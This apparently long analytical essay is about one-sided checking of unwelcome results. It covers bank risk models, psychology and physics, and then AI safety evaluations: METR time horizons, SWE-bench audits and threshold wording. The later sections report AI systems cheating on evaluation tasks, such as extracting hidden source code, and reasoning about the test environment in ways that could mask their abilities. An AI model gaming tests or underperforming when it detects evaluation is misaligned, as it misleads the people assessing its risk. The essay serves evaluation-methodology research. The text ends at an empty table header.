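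The Bayesian defence justifies checking surprising figures, whether they are higher or lower than expected. If the desk's VaR was $88 million yesterday, an unexpected fall to $76 million deserves about as much attention as an unexpected rise to $100 million. A rise from $94 million to $96 million is hardly surprising, so if it prompts a search for overstatement, the likely reason is that it crossed the limit. Reviewers can't use Bayes' rule to justify closely checking unwelcome figures they expected while accepting welcome figures they didn't expect.

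People often want the same result they expect. Expectation and desire both gave JPMorgan's staff reason to favour the new VaR model, and their conclusion alone can't show which mattered more. Little proves more generally, in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, that for anyone whose wishes influence their beliefs, there is a pure Bayesian with different starting beliefs who would reach the same conclusions from any evidence. A plausible Bayesian explanation for a conclusion is therefore only weak evidence that wishes played no part in it.

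One way to separate the two is to record expectations in advance. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) asks people for their median guess, the value they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below, then shows them a message that the truth is higher or lower than that guess. A Bayesian should trust both messages equally, so a difference in trust suggests what the person wants to be true. An organisation could ask its reviewers to write down a median forecast of VaR before each calculation, then compare how hard they check results above and below it.

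Records of the work can also help. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four AI agents identical synthetic medical data and told them that it concerned either alcohol or COVID-19 vaccination. All four had rated alcohol the more likely cause of the cancer. In one version of the data, a faulty analysis hid a real harm, and in another the same fault created a false one. When the fault hid the harm, GLM-5.2's final analysis was the faulty one in 52% of vaccine runs and 4% of alcohol runs. When the fault created a false harm, the figures were 4% for vaccines and 22% for alcohol. A fixed view about how to analyse vaccine data can't easily explain that reversal. Two other agents showed the same pattern, but the fourth, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not.

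Yang calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning that protects an existing belief. The agents had nothing obvious to gain from either answer, so the experiment doesn't test whether wanting a particular result biases a check. The same design could test that if reviewers who wanted a low risk figure saw a fault that lowered it in some cases and raised it in others.

Dorst makes a bolder case for uneven scrutiny in *Rational Polarization*, arguing that when evidence is ambiguous, a rational person's opinion can move in a direction they could have predicted. According to MIT News' *How do reasonable people disagree*, he thinks people reach different conclusions because they look for flaws in different places. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* defends the standard Bayesian view that a rational person can't predict which way their opinion will move, because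 if they could, they should have moved it already. On that view, if everyone can predict that the next revision will lower measured risk, either the current measure is too high or the revision process is biased.

But even if Dorst is right and the reviewers' search was rational, managers and regulators have to use the figure without knowing where the reviewers looked. They will read a VaR of 75 when the right figure is 100.

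## How strong is the evidence that unwelcome results are checked harder?

Evidence on how unevenly people search for errors in practice comes mainly from psychology experiments, from the history of science and from banks.

To show asymmetric checking, a researcher has to watch people check results or count the errors they find in each direction. Much of the evidence is less direct, showing only that figures were wrong in the direction that suited the people who produced them. Asymmetric checking would explain that, but so would deliberate manipulation or, in some cases, an honest forecast that turned out badly.

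### Experiments on motivated scepticism

Psychologists use the term "motivated scepticism" for demanding more evidence before accepting a conclusion one dislikes. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes experiments that Peter Ditto and David Lopez ran in 1992 to test for it. Ditto and Lopez told participants that they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited to see if it changed colour. Some believed that a change meant they had the deficiency, and others believed that it meant they were healthy. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed, which was good news for the first group and bad news for the second. The second group waited longer before accepting the result.

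In another of the experiments, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him, most of it unflattering. They could stop whenever they had made up their minds. Decision Science News reports that participants who liked the student kept turning over cards in the hope of finding something good, while those who disliked him stopped after a few.

Both experiments show asymmetric checking directly, because everyone had the same evidence and only its appeal differed. They also show how it can happen without dishonesty. People stopped looking sooner when they were happy with what they had, but nobody misread a card or lied about a strip.

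The Bayesian defence could explain the test-strip result, though. Suppose 5% of people have the deficiency and the test is wrong 10% of the time. A person who tests as deficient is healthy 68% of the time, while a person who tests as healthy has the deficiency less than 1% of the time. Someone who believed these figures would have good reason to double-check only the bad result, whatever they hoped for. The card experiment is harder to explain this way, but people may expect those they like to be clever.

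A bigger limitation here is that the experiments measured how much effort people put into checking, not how many errors they found. People who waited longer for the strip to change colour found nothing, because it couldn't change. A reviewer who spends twice as long on a model may likewise find only a few more of its flaws.

Edwards and Smith (1996) called it widely accepted that prior beliefs affect how closely people scrutinise information, and set out to explain how. Some later replication work tests related claims. For example, *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) tested the idea that people who reason well use that ability selectively to protect beliefs they value. That test concerns who is most biased and doesn't measure how much longer people check bad news.

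### Scientists checking their own results

Scientists have more training in checking results than the participants in a psychology experiment, and more colleagues to catch their mistakes. *Fooling Ourselves* (Nuzzo, 2015) describes a study by Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004), which observed discussions of 165 experiments in three leading molecular biology laboratories. When a result didn't match expectations, the scientists blamed the way they had run the experiment, rather than their theory, in 88% of cases. When a result did match, they gave it little or no scrutiny.

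This is some of the best evidence that professionals check results asymmetrically in their ordinary work. It concerns unexpected results rather than unwelcome ones, although for a scientist with a theory, an unexpected result is usually unwelcome too. The 88% alone doesn't show that the scientists judged badly, because experiments often go wrong and they may have been right most of the time. The lack of scrutiny for expected results is more worrying, since a flawed experiment will sometimes give the expected answer.

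Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, gave Nuzzo an example from his own work. In 2013 an undergraduate tried to replicate a paper about American elections that Gelman had co-authored five years earlier, and found that Gelman had got the sign of one variable wrong. Gelman said that coding errors often give ridiculous results, which make people search until they find the problem, but he hadn't searched because his results had seemed reasonable.

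If researchers often check unwelcome results harder, published errors should mostly favour the authors, and in psychology they do. Psychologists usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less, meaning that results at least as extreme would turn up no more than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. Nuzzo cites a 2011 analysis of more than 250 psychology papers, in which more than one in ten p-values were incorrect. Of the errors that changed whether a result was significant, over 90% favoured the researchers' expectations.

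For asymmetric checking alone to produce that pattern, authors who made equal numbers of errors in each direction would have to miss the favourable ones at least nine times as often as the others, for instance by missing 90% of the favourable errors and 10% of the rest. The gap in that example is 80 percentage points, compared with 1.4 in Ferman and Finamor's experiment. Other causes probably contributed to the psychologists' errors. Some authors may have rounded a p-value down on purpose. Journals also prefer significant results, as Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) points out, so a paper whose error hid an effect was less likely to be published. The p-values are therefore evidence of a biased outcome, but only weak evidence about how the authors checked their work.

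### Physicists and the accepted value

In 1932 Frank Dunnington, a physicist measuring a property of the electron, warned that it is easy to work unconsciously towards a certain value by looking for corrections that move the result in that direction. Klein and Roodman describe his precaution in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*. He needed to know an angle in his apparatus to calculate his answer, so he asked his machinist to set that angle close to, but not exactly at, 340 degrees, and didn't learn the true value until he had finished.

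Measurements of the speed of light are the classic suspected case of unwelcome results being checked harder. Four measurements made between 1930 and 1940 agreed with each other but differed by 17 kilometres per second from the value physicists later settled on. A later review suggested that an investigator looks for errors until the result is close to the accepted value, and "[t]hen he stops!" This was speculation about the experimenters' habits, and the review did not record what they actually did.

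Klein and Roodman also looked for the pattern in four quantities from modern particle physics, such as the neutron's lifetime. They compared each measurement with the published average at the time and with the average that physicists accepted in 2004. If measurements are independent and unbiased, they should be no closer to the old averages than to the later, more accurate ones.

To measure closeness, they used chi-squared, which divides each measurement's distance from a reference value by its stated error, squares the results and adds them up. If the reference value is right and the stated errors are accurate, chi-squared should be close to the number of measurements, which was about 83 here. It was 131 using the old averages as reference values and 250 using the later ones. A typical measurement was about 1.3 stated errors from the value physicists accepted at the time and about 1.7 from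 the value they accept now.

So the physicists' errors tended to resemble earlier physicists' errors. They may have stopped checking once they got the expected answer. But if several teams used the same technique and it had an unknown fault, their results would also be wrong in the same way. Klein and Roodman make this point themselves. They call the evidence "circumstantial" and the effect not striking, and they admit that they selected the four quantities by hand.

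They also mention two sets of results that people cite as agreeing too well. One, on the average lifetime of a particle called the B meson, had a chi-squared of 4.5 where 13 was expected. Chance would give a value that low less than 2% of the time. The other, on neutrinos from the sun, had 70.2 where 81 was expected, which is hardly suspicious because chance would give a value that low about one time in five.

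MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) put the case more strongly in *Blind analysis*, a *Nature* article. They write that physicists were more likely to confirm past results than refute them, and more often discarded or revised unexpected results. They also write that new estimates were suspiciously close to old ones, citing a memoir by the physicist Richard Feynman, who told a similar story about the charge of the electron. The article argues well for blind analysis, but it adds no new data on how often physicists checked selectively.

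There is also little reason to think that physicists are unusually prone to checking unwelcome results harder. MacCoun told Stanford News (2015) that some areas of physics adopted blind analysis because physicists in them happened to notice the bias and decided to act. In fields where nobody has compared old measurements with better ones, a lack of evidence for the bias is very weak evidence that it is absent.

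### How much room does an honest analyst have?

Asymmetric checking can do much damage only if analysts have enough defensible choices to make. The clearest demonstration that they often do comes from psychology. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) used computer simulations and two experiments to show that flexibility in collecting, analysing and reporting data greatly increases the rate of false findings. In many cases, researchers with this flexibility are more likely to find an effect that doesn't exist than to correctly find no evidence of one.

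Nuzzo describes a stunt that shows how easily this happens. A journalist and a documentary filmmaker took 18 measurements from 15 people, a handful of whom had eaten extra chocolate for a few weeks. If the measurements were independent and chocolate did nothing, the chance that at least one would be significant was 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. The team found three significant results and reported only those, presenting them as "proof" that chocolate helps people lose weight.

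Particle physicists can do the equivalent by adjusting the rules for which events to keep. In an example from Klein and Roodman, an analysis starts with 2,500 events and applies ten rules in turn, each of which should keep 90% of the remaining events. If the analyst tunes the rules so that each keeps 1% more than it should, this produces an apparent signal about three standard deviations above the background. Klein and Roodman add that rules with that much bias usually aren't easy to find.

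The chocolate team meant to mislead, to make a point, but ordinary researchers may do milder versions of the same thing in good faith. In a 2012 survey of more than 2,000 American psychologists, also reported by Nuzzo, 43% said they had decided whether to throw out data only after checking how this would affect the p-value, and half said they had selectively reported studies that "worked". Many defended these practices. Deciding which data to exclude after seeing the effect on the result is close to one-sided approval, and the survey suggests it was common. But the survey relies on self-reports and doesn't show how many exclusions were wrong.

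Analysts acting in good faith can also reach very different answers. Silberzahn and Uhlmann's *Many hands make tight work* (2015) describes how 29 research teams analysed the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't. The median estimate was that dark-skinned players were 1.3 times as likely to get a red card, but the estimates ranged from a slight tendency the other way to a very large effect. A single team that tried several of these methods and stopped when it liked the result could have published almost any of these answers and reasonably defended its method.

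None of this measures how often people check selectively. Simmons and colleagues showed what flexible methods can do. According to Replication Index, many articles used their paper to suggest that a large share of published psychology findings are false. That goes well beyond what the paper showed, because it is a claim about what researchers actually did.

Comparisons of blinded and unblinded studies give more direct evidence about research in practice. Holman, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, found that studies tended to report larger effects and more significant p-values when the researchers knew which subjects had received which treatment. Bias in recording the data could produce this difference, as could bias in checking it. Some of the difference may also reflect general care, since careful researchers may be more likely both to work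 blind and to avoid other mistakes.

### Do banks understate risk when they need to?

Banking is the closest of these settings to the original problem, because banks benefit financially from lower risk figures. Several research groups have compared banks' own figures with later outcomes or with other banks' figures for the same risk.

In *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) found that banks' trading losses exceeded their reported VaR on substantially more days in the quarter after their equity capital fell. In a 2014 draft of the paper, a fall in equity of one standard deviation was associated with three times as many such days. The effect was larger at banks with bigger trading operations and when the financial system as a whole was under stress.

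Market stress could produce some of these low figures without any bias in checking. A VaR model based on past price moves will underestimate risk when markets suddenly become more volatile, and banks tend to lose capital at such times. Begley and colleagues therefore used a point in the Basel rules where the expected benefit of under-reporting changes abruptly, and they say the results support a causal link between the wish to save capital and the low figures. This makes market stress a less convincing explanation, but it doesn't distinguish a bank that deliberately chose a model that gave low figures from one whose staff sincerely looked harder for overstated risk when capital was short.

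The result concerns how the error in a bank's VaR changes when the bank is short of capital, so even a bank whose VaR is usually too high could show the same pattern.

Under the Basel rules, banks can use internal models to estimate the probability that each borrower will default, and a lower estimate means less capital. In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied individual loans in Germany after regulators introduced this approach. They found that banks systematically under-reported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. In a 2016 version of the paper, the internal estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. If a bank had predicted a default rate of 1%, an error of that size would mean an actual rate of 1.5% to 2%.

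*Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, a related study of German lending, found that banks' default estimates were not too optimistic for loans that stayed under the traditional approach, where the estimates didn't determine capital. An unexpected recession should have made the estimates look too optimistic for both groups of loans. This is strong evidence that the incentive mattered, but again the researchers saw the estimates and the defaults, not the meetings in which banks approved their models.

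Several banks often share a large loan, and each estimates the same borrower's chance of default. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared these estimates without having to wait for defaults, and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk. This held when they allowed for lasting differences between banks, so constant optimism at some banks can't alone explain it. The gap was wider for large, risky and opaque loans, where there is more room for judgement. In their 2014 staff report, estimates of default probability differed by as much as one percentage point across a bank's portfolio.

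The estimates from banks with little capital also explained the interest rates on the loans less well. If those banks had simply known something reassuring about their borrowers, their estimates should have been more informative. The result is consistent with banks deliberately understating the figures, but also with one-sided corrections, which would lower estimates for reasons unrelated to the borrower.

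Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found more mixed results at nine large American banks. The banks disagreed a lot about the chance that a shared borrower would default, but only a few were systematically above or below the median bank, so most of the disagreement was scatter rather than bias. Many banks did differ systematically in how much they expected to lose if a borrower defaulted, and these differences significantly affected their required capital.

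All these studies compare figures, whereas *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, by Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, examines the modelling choices that produce them, such as how many past days a VaR model uses and how it simulates losses. These choices systematically affected reported risk, and banks with little equity tended to make less conservative ones. Such choices of method are closer to what happened at JPMorgan. The findings suggest that banks consider the result when they select a method, or at least that the result influences which methods they keep. Showing asymmetric checking would also require knowing which alternatives the banks considered and how closely they examined each.

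### The European Central Bank's review

In principle, a supervisor can go into a bank and inspect its model, which outside researchers can't do. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, did this in its targeted review of internal models. By its own account, which Finadium reprinted, it carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. When it announced the results in April 2021, it had found more than 5,000 problems that banks had to fix.

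The ECB's review raised risk-weighted assets for the models it covered by a net total of about €275 billion, or 12%. At a capital requirement of 10%, banks would need €27.5 billion more capital. According to *ECB's models review heaped €275bn of extra RWAs on banks*, the banks' main capital ratio fell by an average of 0.71 percentage points.

If banks' errors had been equally likely to raise and lower risk, and the ECB had corrected both kinds alike, the increases and decreases should have roughly cancelled out. Instead, measured risk rose 12% across 65 banks. Reuters' *ECB finds top euro zone banks underreport risk* (2021) described the whole €275 billion as risk that banks had undercounted, and the ECB drew much the same conclusion in its press release.

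That reading is probably too strong. In a newsletter from the same year, the ECB explained that it had intervened both where capital requirements were potentially too low and where the right level was highly uncertain. In most of these cases, it required banks to multiply their estimates by a set factor or apply a minimum to them until they had repaired the model. These measures can only raise risk figures, so a bank with a messy but accurate model could have ended up with a higher RWA. The total doesn't separate such cases from real understatement.

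The supervisors may also have looked harder for flaws that lowered measured risk, because they get blamed when a bank fails with too little capital but seldom when a bank holds too much. Using the review as evidence about banks' checking would require sorting the 5,000 findings by whether each flaw had lowered or raised measured risk. Even if most had lowered it, that bias could have several causes.

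### AI systems and the people who test them

Of the studies here, Yang's experiment with AI agents comes closest to testing whether AI systems that do research check unwelcome results harder. But it recorded only the analysis each agent ended up with, and it can't show what an agent would do if a low score helped the company that built it.

None of the studies discussed here measures whether AI evaluators check unwelcome results harder. The argument that they do is an analogy with other settings. A developer close to a launch has a financial interest in the result, as a bank short of capital does, and its evaluators have at least as many defensible choices to make as the 29 teams studying red cards had.

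However, it may be harder to predict which results get checked harder in AI safety evaluation than in a bank. A researcher who designs a test for dangerous capabilities may be pleased when a system scores high, because a striking result gets attention and shows that the test works. That researcher might check a low score harder than a high one, while a product manager at the same company might do the opposite.

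## Which choices in an AI safety evaluation can lower measured risk?

An AI developer makes many choices between writing the first test task and deciding whether to release a system. At each step in the earlier example of the 50 practice break-ins, the developer's staff could justify either a revision that lowers measured risk or one that raises it.

| Choice | Revision that lowers measured risk | Revision that raises it |
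|---|---|---|
| Task set | Drop break-ins with published solutions, which the system may have memorised | Drop break-ins that a misconfigured server makes impossible |
| Elicitation | Remove tools that few attackers have | Add tools that attackers already use |
| Number of attempts | Count only the first, because a failed break-in alerts the defenders | Count the best of ten, because an attacker can keep trying |
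| Scoring and graders | Fail break-ins that exploited a bug in the test | Pass break-ins by a route the grader didn't recognise |
| Human baseline | Time experts who already know the software | Allow for experts who gave up |
| Statistical fit | Correct a curve that flatters the system on long tasks | Correct a curve that does the opposite |
| Wording of the threshold | Require break-ins without human help | Include break-ins by a novice whom the system helps |
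| Safeguards assumed | Test with the filters that users will face | Test without them, in case someone gets round them |
| Final judgement | Discount a high score because the practice networks had no defenders | Discount a low score because the testers had only a week |

In several rows, the developer could make both revisions, and often should. Making only the revisions that lower measured risk would bias the score, just as one-sided repairs biased the VaR model.

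A higher score means more measured risk in the break-in test, which measures a dangerous capability, but usually less in a test of safeguards. Suppose the developer sends its system 200 requests for help with break-ins and the filters block 180, or 90%. If reviewers look at the 20 requests that got through and discard 10 as harmless, the score rises to 180 out of 190, or about 95%, and measured risk falls. If they look at failed attempts in the break-in test and find some that the grader should have passed, both the score and measured risk rise. More effort by the testers tends to raise measured risk in both tests, because better tools help the system break in and better-disguised requests get past the filters.

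### Changing the tasks

Some of the best-documented revisions come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It measures a system's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the system is expected to complete half the time. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR has no product to launch, so its revisions are poor evidence about commercial pressure, but they show how much reasonable choices can change a result.

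In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its test set from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also revised 53 tasks and switched to different testing software. The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. The time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose by 55%, while those of two versions of the much older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

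METR published the old and new figures side by side. It also ran five systems on the old tasks with both the old and new software, which amounts to a parallel run. Changing only the software lowered Opus 4.5's time horizon from 289 minutes to 270, while changing both the software and the tasks raised it to 320. METR attributed the changes in horizon mainly to the tasks and to random noise. Even with the new tasks, the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, so the overall rise of 31 minutes is too small to mean much.

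METR generally removed or revised a task because its description was confusing, its scoring was faulty or a system could easily cheat on it. Clarifying a description tends to raise scores, while preventing cheating tends to lower them. METR acknowledged that it had no rigid criteria for choosing tasks and that the new ones probably differ slightly in difficulty, but it judged the new set better overall. That seems reasonable, but a company whose model scored just over a risk threshold could give the same justification for a new set that happened to bring the score back under it.

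Excluding a small share of tasks can greatly change an evaluation's result. In March, METR (2026) recalculated horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most systems' horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6, a newer system, fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Excluding public tasks is a sensible precaution, since a developer might have trained its system on them. Anthropic told METR that it had not, and Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at the kind of optimisation problem that several of the public tasks involve, which may explain the drop. An evaluator who wanted a lower figure could still have justified the 40% reduction as a precaution.

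*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) revised METR's measurements again in November. The new tasks include some much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One required AI systems to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. Longer tasks allow a system's measured capability to rise, while tasks that need judgement can keep it low.

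Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and that data from inside OpenAI and Google imply far shorter horizons on real work. A developer could therefore lower measured risk by switching to messier tasks and call the new test more realistic. That may be true when the danger is automated AI research, which involves a lot of messy work, but it is less likely for network break-ins, where success is usually clear.

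### Tools and attempts

Evaluators run an AI system inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools and manages its work on a task. The choice of scaffold can affect the score more than most differences between systems do. GPT-4 scored 2.7% on a coding test with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024).

A change of scaffold can lower measured risk without anyone intending it. On the same tasks, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes on METR's old testing software to 6.0 minutes on its new software, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78. METR found that both systems scored significantly better on the old software, probably because its scaffold suited them slightly better. METR switched because other evaluators widely used the new software.

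METR's normal procedure includes checks for problems that would make a score too low or too high. It first tries a system on a small, separate set of tasks, chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures, which tends to raise the score. After the main runs, it looks for successes that came from cheating, which lowers the score, and checks that the system had enough computing budget to finish.

The number of attempts matters most for tasks that a system solves only some of the time. METR reports that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. GPT-5 would score about 67% on these tasks if a single success counted as solving a task, and about 33% if every attempt had to succeed. The lower figure is better for judging whether anyone could rely on the system.

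### Auditing only the failures

A grader can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. Someone who rechecks only the rejected answers may find some that were correct, but won't see the wrong answers that the grader accepted.

OpenAI rechecked failures in this way for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. The system being tested writes a fix for each problem, and the fix passes if it satisfies hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in at least 82 of the problems (59.4%). The most common flaw was a test that required a detail the problem description didn't mention, such as a specific function name.

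Suppose a system solves 400 of the 500 problems, or 80%. If it failed all 82 flawed ones, removing them would raise its score to 400 out of 418, or 96%. If it passed 31 of them, its score would still rise to 369 out of 418, or 88%. Removing problems raises a system's score whenever it does worse on them than on the rest, as it usually will if the auditors picked those problems because systems failed them.

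OpenAI did examine passes in a different way. It noticed that a later system, GPT-5.2, had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the system's reasoning contained information from the software's release notes that the problem didn't supply. OpenAI then probed systems from three companies for memorised material on every problem in the set, and found examples in every system. Memorised solutions make scores too high. So OpenAI looked for bad graders only among the failures, but it looked for another source of error among the passes. It responded by abandoning the benchmark rather than claiming a higher score.

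Checking only failures also has an innocent explanation. In Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, Olivia Watkins of OpenAI's evaluation team explains that a flaw in a problem is much easier to find with a very capable system's best attempt to look at than without one. When a strong system keeps failing a problem, it is also reasonable to suspect that the problem is flawed.

Some of the passes were also wrong. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran each project's full set of tests on three coding tools' fixes that had passed SWE-bench Verified. On average, 7.8% failed. After also inspecting a sample of fixes that behaved differently from the human-written ones, they estimated that the benchmark overstated success rates by 6.2 percentage points. The tools were older than the systems OpenAI was worried about, so the size of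 the error may have changed.

A developer that uses a benchmark to advertise a coding product will be pleased to learn that its system failed because of bad tests, but in a danger test the same discovery raises measured risk and could put the system over a threshold.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by cleaning up an older benchmark that it was using to track dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework. The older benchmark underestimated what systems could do. Reviewers rated each problem on whether the description was too vague and whether the tests might reject valid solutions, both of which make scores too low. They could report other flaws, such as tests that were easy to game, in a free-text box. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new version, up from 16% on the old one. This one-sided search raised measured risk, which is evidence against the claim that developers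 always push it down. But higher scores were also good publicity for coding systems, so this case doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a test where high scores would only cause it problems.

In a later audit of a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI set out to check both failures and successes. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. Human reviewers said the main flaw in 9.4% of the problems was that the tests let incomplete fixes pass. The figure was 4.1% in a parallel review led by AI agents, the largest difference between the two reviews. If the human reviewers were right, a developer that relied on the agents would have missed over half of these flaws, which make scores too high.

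### Scoring a system that cheats

METR looks for cheating by rechecking successes, so its searches mostly lower measured risk. METR (2026) reported in June that it had caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public system it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave the system a horizon of 11.3 hours (confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the runs in which it cheated gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting those runs as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR published all three estimates and called none of them robust. Its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

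Each rule can be defended. A system that copies the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, so counting the run as a failure seems fair. But the system might have solved the task without cheating if it had tried, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. Discarding the runs avoids guessing, but it left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have been especially informative. It also overstates ability if the system cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting cheating as success makes little sense as a measure of programming skill, but if the danger is hacking, breaking into the test's hidden files is relevant evidence of ability.

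METR had its rule before it saw these results, so it didn't choose the lowest of the three figures because it was low. A developer that adopted the same rule after seeing 270 hours would still have a good argument for it, but readers would have more reason to worry. The result also depends on how thoroughly evaluators look for cheating, since any they miss counts as success. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a system cheats, so the instructions are another thing evaluators can revise.

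Counting cheating as failure would probably change some companies' scores much more than others'. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, the probability of cheating ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok.

### Human times and fitted curves

METR's horizons also depend on how long the tasks take people. Where it can, METR averages the times of people who succeeded, but it had such times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January set and estimated the rest. METR calculates that about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are more likely to be too long than too short, because overestimating a task's length can place it among the longest. One rough correction for these errors cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours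 38 minutes, although METR warns against relying heavily on the exact number.

Another reasonable correction raises the figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, accounts for people who attempted a task and failed. A task that some people fail is probably harder than the successful times alone suggest, and including the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. An evaluator who made only one of these corrections could honestly report a much higher or a much lower figure, depending on which one.

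METR turns a system's results into a horizon by fitting a curve for its chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer, and finding the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Until March 2026, the calculation mistakenly included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. For the strongest systems, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so their horizons were too long. Correcting the mistake cut recent systems' horizons by up to 20%.

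METR recorded the correction in its public change log on 3 March. On 20 March it published a full explanation, with a chart of the original and corrected values for every system. It described the change as fixing a mistake, and anyone with the data can check the fix because the analysis code is public.

The discovery prompted METR to look for other weaknesses in the calculation. Using other reasonable curves lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 35%, but raised their 80% horizons, the length of task that a system is expected to complete four times out of five, by up to 100%. Switching curves could therefore lower a developer's measured risk if its threshold was based on the 50% horizon, but raise it if the threshold was based on the 80% horizon.

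Better results can also lower the fitted time horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because its occasional failures on those tasks had been flattening the curve.

METR could compare the curves without considering whether anyone would like the results. It left out one group of related tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the remaining tasks and predicted the results for the missing group. The version that predicted best used the same steepness for every system and put Opus 4.6 at a little over eight hours instead of twelve. Better predictions are a much better argument for a lower figure than the fact that the method is defensible.

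Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found more flexible models that predicted held-out results better. In these models, tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

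### From a score to a decision

Even when everyone accepts the figures, the wording of a threshold can decide whether a system has reached it. METR reported in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic's threshold of "dramatic acceleration" had already been crossed.

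Suppose a developer's policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. The pace has doubled, and AI accounts for 60% of the extra speed. If the threshold counts speedup from any source, the developer has reached it. If it counts only the speedup from AI, the developer is still below it, at 1.6 times the original pace. The developer could defend the narrower wording as a better measure of what AI contributes, or the broader wording as easier to check.

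Developers also have to decide which safeguards to assume are in place. If the break-in system scores 58% without its filters and 5% with them, the 5% is a fair guide to what an ordinary customer could do, but the 58% matters if someone steals the system or gets around the filters. Adding filters can reduce the real danger, but a developer that reports only the filtered score assumes that the filters will stay in place and work. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received both the final version and one that it calls "railfree".

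A system that recognises a test may also hold back its abilities or behave better than usual, which would make measured risk too low. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment.

Finally, people have to weigh all the evidence together. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group does this. When o3 and o4-mini launched, OpenAI reported that the group had reviewed their test results and determined that neither system reached the company's High threshold in any of the three areas it tracks. METR didn't trust any of its three horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the system was not far ahead of its rivals and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

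That conclusion is plausible, but a long-term trend is a poor way to spot a system that departs from it, and the other scores came from the company that wanted to release the system. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions. Someone more cautious could have taken the 71-hour estimate as a reason to delay the decision and run more tests.

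## What have AI developers changed shortly before a release?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish dated versions of their safety frameworks, so outsiders can count the days between a change in the rules and the next release. Anthropic (2026) also logs revisions to its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and usually gives a reason. In the table, a rule is looser if it makes it easier for a system to pass or for the company to comply.

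| Date | Change | Direction | Next major release | Reason given |
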